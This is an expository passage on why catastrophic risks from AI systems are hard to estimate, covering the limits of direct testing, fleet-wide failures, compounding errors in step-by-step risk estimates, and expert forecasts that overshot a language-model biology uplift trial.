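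Ruling out even a small chance of catastrophe by direct testing would take an impractical number of trials. Showing that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in ten years would take about three million ten-year periods without a disaster. A developer could run many copies at the same time, but copies of the same model share the same flaws, so they aren't independent tests. The laboratory trial has a similar limit. Even if none of the 77 people with language models had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been almost 4%. At that rate, almost 40 of every 1,000 people who tried would succeed, and one success is enough for an attack.

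Small accidents are a poor substitute for this missing evidence. Engineers can use minor crashes to estimate how often serious ones will happen if both have similar causes. But a disaster that killed 1,000 people on the roads would probably come from something that affected the whole fleet at once, such as a faulty update or a cyberattack, and engineers can learn little about the chance of that from years of minor crashes.

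The usual alternative is to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Experiments can supply some of the estimates, such as how much a language model helps with laboratory work, and experts have to guess the rest. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if there are five steps and each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the final probability is too low by a factor of 243.

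The laboratory trial gives some idea of how accurate such guesses are. Before the results were known, biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people with the internet alone and 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The predictions were too high by a factor of about two for the first group and five for the second, even though the experiment lasted only eight weeks and had a clear definition of success.
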